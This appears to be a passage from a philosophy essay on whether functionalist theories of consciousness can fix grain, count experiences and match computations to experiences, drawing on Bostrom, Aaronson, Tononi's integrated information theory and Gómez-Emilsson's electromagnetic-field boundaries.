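Whether someone has a toothache shouldn't depend on how we name a system's states or on the grain, which is how finely we group them. A theory can easily ignore names, but the grain is harder to ignore, because no interesting computation survives every change of grain. If we put all of a system's states into one group, for example, the description no longer contains any changes of state. So a theory needs a rule that selects one or more grains and gives the same answer whoever applies it.

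Physics offers a model for such a rule. Observers in relative motion measure different lengths for the same spaceship, but they can all agree on the greatest length that any observer would measure, which is the length found by an observer travelling with it. Similarly, a theory of experience can select the grain at which some quantity is greatest. The theorist then has to explain why experience should depend on that quantity.

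Relativity also matters to a computer whose parts are far apart. If two events happen at the same time for one observer, then an observer moving at speed *v* along the line between them finds a gap of about

> *vd*/*c*²

between them, where *d* is the distance and *c* the speed of light. Suppose a computer consists of two processors 12,000 kilometres apart, each taking a billion steps per second. For someone who passes at 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the gap is 4 microseconds, and each processor takes 4,000 steps in that time. The two observers therefore disagree about which state of the left processor goes with a given state of the right one. If an experience depended on the state of the whole machine at an instant, they could disagree about what the machine felt.

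The state of Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton lists the substates of all the parts at one time, which is a problem because observers in different reference frames can disagree about which events are simultaneous. A functionalist can solve this problem by making each part's next state depend on the signals that have reached that part. All observers agree on the order of two events if a signal could travel from one to the other, so they agree on the network of causes.

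Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, worry about theories that require events in different parts of the brain to be exactly simultaneous. If you walked past someone, the events that supposedly bind her experience together would not be simultaneous in your reference frame. You might then have to conclude that you were the only conscious being. They acknowledge that a theory can avoid this by tolerating small timing differences, but it then needs a threshold. In practice the threshold could be very large compared with these differences, because at walking pace they are roughly 10⁻¹⁸ seconds across a brain, while a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second.

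Changing the description language affects only rules that measure description length, such as Tomasik's weights, so a functionalist who doesn't use such rules can ignore the change.

### How many toothaches

Aaronson raises the problem of counting in a passage that Johnson quotes. He imagines a computer that runs a simulation of your brain three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors. He asks whether this produces three copies of your consciousness, and whether it matters if the runs take place on different planets or in different centuries. He also asks whether the redundancy in your own brain means that there are several of you already.

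The count may depend on how often the computer votes. If it votes only at the end, the three runs are independent. If we changed a bit in one run, that run would continue from its new state as the program requires. Each run therefore meets Chalmers's conditions by itself, and a functionalist should count three. But if the computer votes after every step and copies the result to all three runs, changing a bit in one has no lasting effect because the other two outvote it. No run follows the program by itself, though the majority does, so the functionalist should count one.

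A computer could also take a vote among its three copies every thousand steps. Each copy would then run the program independently between votes, and it is unclear whether we should count one experience or three.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers a simpler case, in which two brains are in identical states. He says the physical facts are clear, since two lumps of matter are going through identical processes, but we still have to decide whether they give rise to one experience or two. He argues for two, and adds that if copying a brain in severe pain didn't increase the amount of pain, there would seem to be no moral objection to making the copy.

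Bostrom's conclusion that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one, is convincing. Suppose that patients in two hospitals happen to have identical brain states, including a toothache. If they shared a single experience, giving one of them an anaesthetic would relieve no pain, because the other's brain would still produce that experience. Bostrom adds that if computation produces experience, a rule for when a system implements a computation must also determine how many times the computation is taking place.

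The *slicing problem* is a thought experiment that makes duplication much easier. It starts with a computer made of water pipes, in which a stream stands for 1 and a dry pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe, but a single stream shoots past the cup into a drain. Swapping the output and the drain gives an XOR gate. With these two gates and a pipe that always runs, we can build any digital circuit, including one that performs whatever computation suffices for a toothache.

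Now we slide a thin sheet lengthwise down the middle of every pipe and gate. The water on each side follows the same course as before, but the two sides no longer affect each other. If we put dye in the water on one side, it stays there. We have two computers, and we can turn them back into one by pulling out the sheet.

If each computer has its own toothache, the sheet doubles the number of toothaches without adding any water, and more sheets would produce more. If identical computations instead share one experience, the number stays the same until the two sides differ. We then have to say whether a second experience appears as soon as one bit is different, emerges gradually, or begins at some threshold. Sharing also has a strange moral consequence. We could reduce three people with similar pains to one sufferer by making their brain states identical, perhaps by making the mildest pain worse.

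The test we used for the voting computer gives a reason to count two toothaches once the sheet is in place. The sheet lets us stop the stream in the front half of a pipe and leave it running in the back half, which we couldn't do before because the water would spread across. But if the water flows smoothly, it takes the same course with or without the sheet, just as Maudlin's machine Olympia did the same thing with or without the extra metal. So a functionalist who counts this way has to accept that the number of toothaches depends on what the water would have done if we had stopped the stream in one half.

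In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom argues that unreliable components, or different degrees of parallelism, can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. A sheet with holes that let some water across may be an example. If half of the pipes had sheets and half did not, "one and a half" might describe the machinery well, but it is hard to understand what half of an additional toothache would be.

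Quantum computers make counting experiences even harder. Aaronson describes a computer that simulates your brain and then runs the simulation backwards to erase its intermediate results. He asks whether you would have the same experience twice, or not at all because the two runs together change nothing. A functionalist needn't accept either answer. She thinks the steps matter as well as the overall result, so the lack of overall change doesn't rule out an experience. The reversed run also follows a different table of transitions, so it needn't repeat the first run's experience.

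In another of Aaronson's examples, the computer puts a yes-or-no question to your simulated brain in a hundred stages. At each stage, the part of the quantum state that runs the simulation has an amplitude of 0.01, which is squared to give a probability of 0.0001. If your answer is yes, the total probability that the simulation ever ran is about 1 per cent, but the computer still gets your answer. Aaronson asks whether you were conscious in just that 1 per cent of the quantum state or the entire system was. Functionalists can't answer this by counting classical machines.

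### Which computation goes with which experience

Johnson illustrates the problem of matching with a disagreement between Tomasik and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both hold computational views of consciousness. Tomasik believes that many animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky has said he is confident that animals aren't conscious, because they lack higher-order reasoning. The two could agree about every neuron in a dog's brain and still disagree about whether the dog is in pain. Johnson concludes that functionalism can't settle even the easy cases.

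This is a good objection to Tomasik's version, on which there is no deep fact for them to disagree about. If there is such a fact, one of them is wrong, as people can be about any theory's consequences. But Johnson is right that "the right computation suffices" leaves open which computation is right.

Johnson prefers to start from experience. He assumes that we can represent every experience precisely by some mathematical object, and proposes that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. He says nobody yet knows whether this is correct. A functionalist could also start from experience and match computations to experiences by their structure. People see orange as between red and yellow, for example, so the computational states for orange should be related in a similar way to those for red and yellow.

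However, matching by structure can't distinguish states that can change places without altering the system's rules. The network of five lamps described earlier stores the pattern on, on, off, off, on and its opposite, off, off, on, on, off. Swapping the words "on" and "off" leaves the rules the same but exchanges the two patterns. A theory that ignores names therefore gives no basis for calling one pattern pleasant and the other painful. Real brains probably have few exact symmetries of this kind, so this may not be a serious problem for functionalists. Under such a theory, though, pleasure and pain must have different places in the system's organisation.

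### The grain with the most effective information

Hoel's effective information can select a grain without an observer having to choose one. It measures how much we can infer about a system's present state from its next state when we set the system to each possible state equally often.

When our switch jumped at random, the description "touching" or "apart" scored highest. When it moves in a fixed order, the description with four separate positions scores highest, because we can work out exactly where the switch was from its next position.

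| | Four separate positions | "Touching" or "apart" |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Fixed order | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The rule selects two states for the random switch and four for the regular one. But an electrician would treat these as the same switch, since the contacts in both either stay together or stay apart. Similarly, if we replaced a noisy neuron with a more regular silicon part, the next neuron might respond just as before, but the rule might select a different grain for the brain. A functionalist can use the rule because it doesn't refer to any material, but the amount of noise a material produces may still affect which grain the rule selects.

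The same holds for systems other than switches. If a system has *n* states, each leading deterministically to a state that no other leads to, its effective information is log₂ *n* bits. A coarser description with *m* states can't have more than log₂ *m*. The finest description of a sealed system with such laws therefore always has the most effective information. A coarser one can have more only if the system is noisy or if several states lead to the same one. Noise often comes from something we have left outside the system, so where we draw the boundary can determine which description has the most effective information.

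The requirement to use each state equally often also has a large effect on the score. The contacts touch three-quarters of the time if we choose equally among the four positions, but half of the time if we choose equally between "touching" and "apart". If we test the coarser description with the contacts touching three-quarters of the time, its score falls from 1 bit to 0.81, the same as for the random switch's four separate positions. Grouping states can never raise the score if we keep the same frequencies, so the coarser description scores higher only because we use its states equally often.

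The result can also change if we start with a different list of states, so effective information doesn't solve the problem of choosing a starting description.

### The system with the most integrated information

Effective information doesn't determine where a system ends. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy explain that the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg asked in 1998 why experience occurs at the level of a whole person. A cell is part of an organ, the organ is part of a body, and the body is part of a society, and parts affect one another at each level.

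Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives a rule for the boundary as well as the grain. In outline, we divide a system in two, replace the signals that cross the division with random noise, and measure how much this changes the causes and effects within the system. The system's integrated information, Φ, is the change at the division where noise makes the least difference. We repeat this for every set of parts and every grain. According to the theory, a set is conscious if it has a higher Φ than any overlapping set, and the structure of its causes and effects determines what the experience is like.

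This rule deals with all three of Johnson's tasks. It selects one structure from each group of overlapping candidates, counts one experience for that structure, and matches the experience to it. In the slicing problem, it counts two experiences once the sheet is in place, because each half of the computer has the same structure as the original.

Comparing two machines that count 0, 1, 2, 3 and start again shows how the rule differs from functionalism. An ordinary binary counter changes its low bit at every tick and its high bit only when the low bit is 1. The other machine uses a *Gray code*, in which only one bit changes at a time. At each tick, its left bit takes the right bit's previous value, and its right bit takes the opposite of the left bit's previous value.

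| Count | Binary counter | Gray-code counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |

A two-bit binary counter and a two-bit Gray-code counter implement the same four-state automaton, but they differ in Φ. In the binary counter, the high bit never affects the low bit, so blocking signals in that direction changes nothing and Φ for the pair is zero. In the Gray-code counter, each bit affects the other, so blocking signals in either direction changes something and Φ is positive.

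A functionalist who follows Chalmers can accept this difference because she already takes a system's parts into account. The comparison between overlapping sets is harder for her. Suppose engineers gradually strengthen a link between two people's brains. When the joined system's Φ becomes higher than that of either brain, the two people's experiences end and a single new one begins. This could happen even if each brain still followed the same rules, since, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out, a subsystem's table of transitions can stay the same when another system's Φ exceeds its own. But if performing the right computation suffices for an experience, the experience can't end just because an overlapping system has become more integrated.

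Tononi also holds that an ordinary computer wouldn't have a brain's experience just because it simulated the brain in detail, since its transistors affect one another in a different pattern. A silicon machine could have the experience if its physical parts affected one another in the right pattern. So the theory doesn't require a particular material, but it isn't a form of computational functionalism.

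Φ doesn't depend on names, and we don't have to choose a grain or boundary because we compare them all. But we still have to specify the smallest parts and time steps to consider, and for a machine spread over a large distance, we would have to define those steps in a way that doesn't depend on the observer's motion. Tononi and his colleagues have also measured the loss differently in different versions of the theory. Their choice of measure is a hypothesis about nature rather than a frame, but a different measure can select a different system.

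It is also very hard to test what the theory selects. A nematode worm has 302 neurons, which form about 8 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets before we consider different grains. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ask why people seem to lose consciousness after damage to the cerebral cortex, when the experience could move to whichever remaining system has the highest Φ. Tononi could reply that some experience continues there but that this system can't report it. That reply would be consistent with the theory, but nobody could check it by asking the patient.

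### Closed regions in an electromagnetic field

In *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary Problem*, Gómez-Emilsson (2022) looks for boundaries in physics itself. He assumes that the universe is one field of consciousness and proposes that the field's topology divides it into separate experiences. Topological features are those that survive stretching and bending. For example, the segments of a long balloon twisted into a dog remain separate however we squeeze them.

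Gómez-Emilsson and Percy apply this idea to the brain's electromagnetic field. They suggest that field lines may close on themselves and form separate pockets, perhaps a few centimetres across and lasting a few milliseconds, and that each pocket would have its own point of view. A brain might contain billions of these pockets, but they propose that only one at a time takes in activity from the brain's immediate memory, and that this produces our sense of continuing from moment to moment.

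Gómez-Emilsson thinks evolution used such pockets because they can act as a whole. He compares this to a soap film between three posts, which settles into a very short connection between them as each part of the film reduces its own tension. If a pocket trapped energy, its vibrations would depend on its entire shape, and its field could then affect the neurons around it.

This view is not functionalist, because a computer can simulate a pocket without containing one. Gómez-Emilsson concludes that today's digital computers have at most trivial experiences. But a simulation that included the field's effects on neurons would presumably still complain of a toothache. He would have to explain why that complaint wasn't evidence of pain, even though it arose through the same steps as ours.

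Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say that topological boundaries are the same for all observers in relativity. This is true once we have identified a region as a set of events in space and time. Observers give these events different positions and times, but changing from one observer's description to another's doesn't tear the region or join separate regions. It is less clear whether the observers would identify the same region in the first place.

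They might not if they used field lines, because electric and magnetic fields depend on the observer's motion. Someone at rest in a magnetic field of 1 tesla may find no electric field at all, while someone moving across it at 10 metres per second finds one of 10 volts per metre. The two observers would draw different lines through the same place. They do agree on the values of

> **E** · **B** and *E*² − *c*²*B*²,

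where **E** and **B** are the electric and magnetic fields. A surface on which one of these quantities is zero would therefore be the same for every observer. So a frame-invariant boundary is possible, but someone has to define it. Gómez-Emilsson admits that there is no leading candidate for the exact topological feature.

There are simpler problems too. Magnetic field lines have no ends, but they can wind on forever without closing, whereas Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say they almost always form closed loops. The brain's magnetic field is far weaker than the Earth's, by a factor of hundreds of millions when measured outside the head, so lines of the total field run almost straight through the head. In an MRI scanner, the outside field is tens of thousands of times stronger than the Earth's, yet patients stay conscious.

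Gómez-Emilsson and Percy limit a pocket's boundary to one range of frequencies. This would exclude steady fields, but we have to choose the range. It is also unclear why a closed line would act as a barrier, since electromagnetic waves in empty space pass through one another. The proposal therefore needs a definition of the boundary and evidence that brains produce it.

### Whether other physicalists have to choose too

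Tomasik has a general reply to critics who reject functionalism because it requires interpretation. He considers the theory that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. If anything with the right structure counts as a C-fibre, then any large block of matter contains one, in the sense that a block of marble contains every statue a sculptor could carve from it. We can make the fibre "fire" by picking out a slightly different shape at each moment.

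Requiring the fibre to contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen doesn't rule out contrived mappings, because muscle contains these elements too, and a mapping can rearrange its atoms into the shape of a nerve. Requiring the right elements in their actual places does rule out such mappings, but it also excludes any creature whose nerves are made differently. Tomasik concludes that every theory of this kind must balance including too much against including too little.

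Tomasik's reply is a good one to anyone who rejects functionalism just because it requires choices, since Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also have to choose a feature of the field, and Tononi has to choose a measure of integration. But it doesn't give functionalists a rule for making their choices. Tomasik says that some systems are more naturally described as running a certain algorithm, just as some objects are more naturally described as tables. We can leave it to convention whether a flat rock at a picnic is a table. Tomasik accepts this for consciousness too, but someone who thinks there is always a fact about whether a person has a toothache can't.

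Other physicalists may also have fewer choices to make. Someone who identifies pain with a physical quantity, such as the energy of a field, can measure it without first deciding which states count as 0 and 1. She still has to choose which region to measure because, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out, an electromagnetic field grows weaker with distance but never ends.
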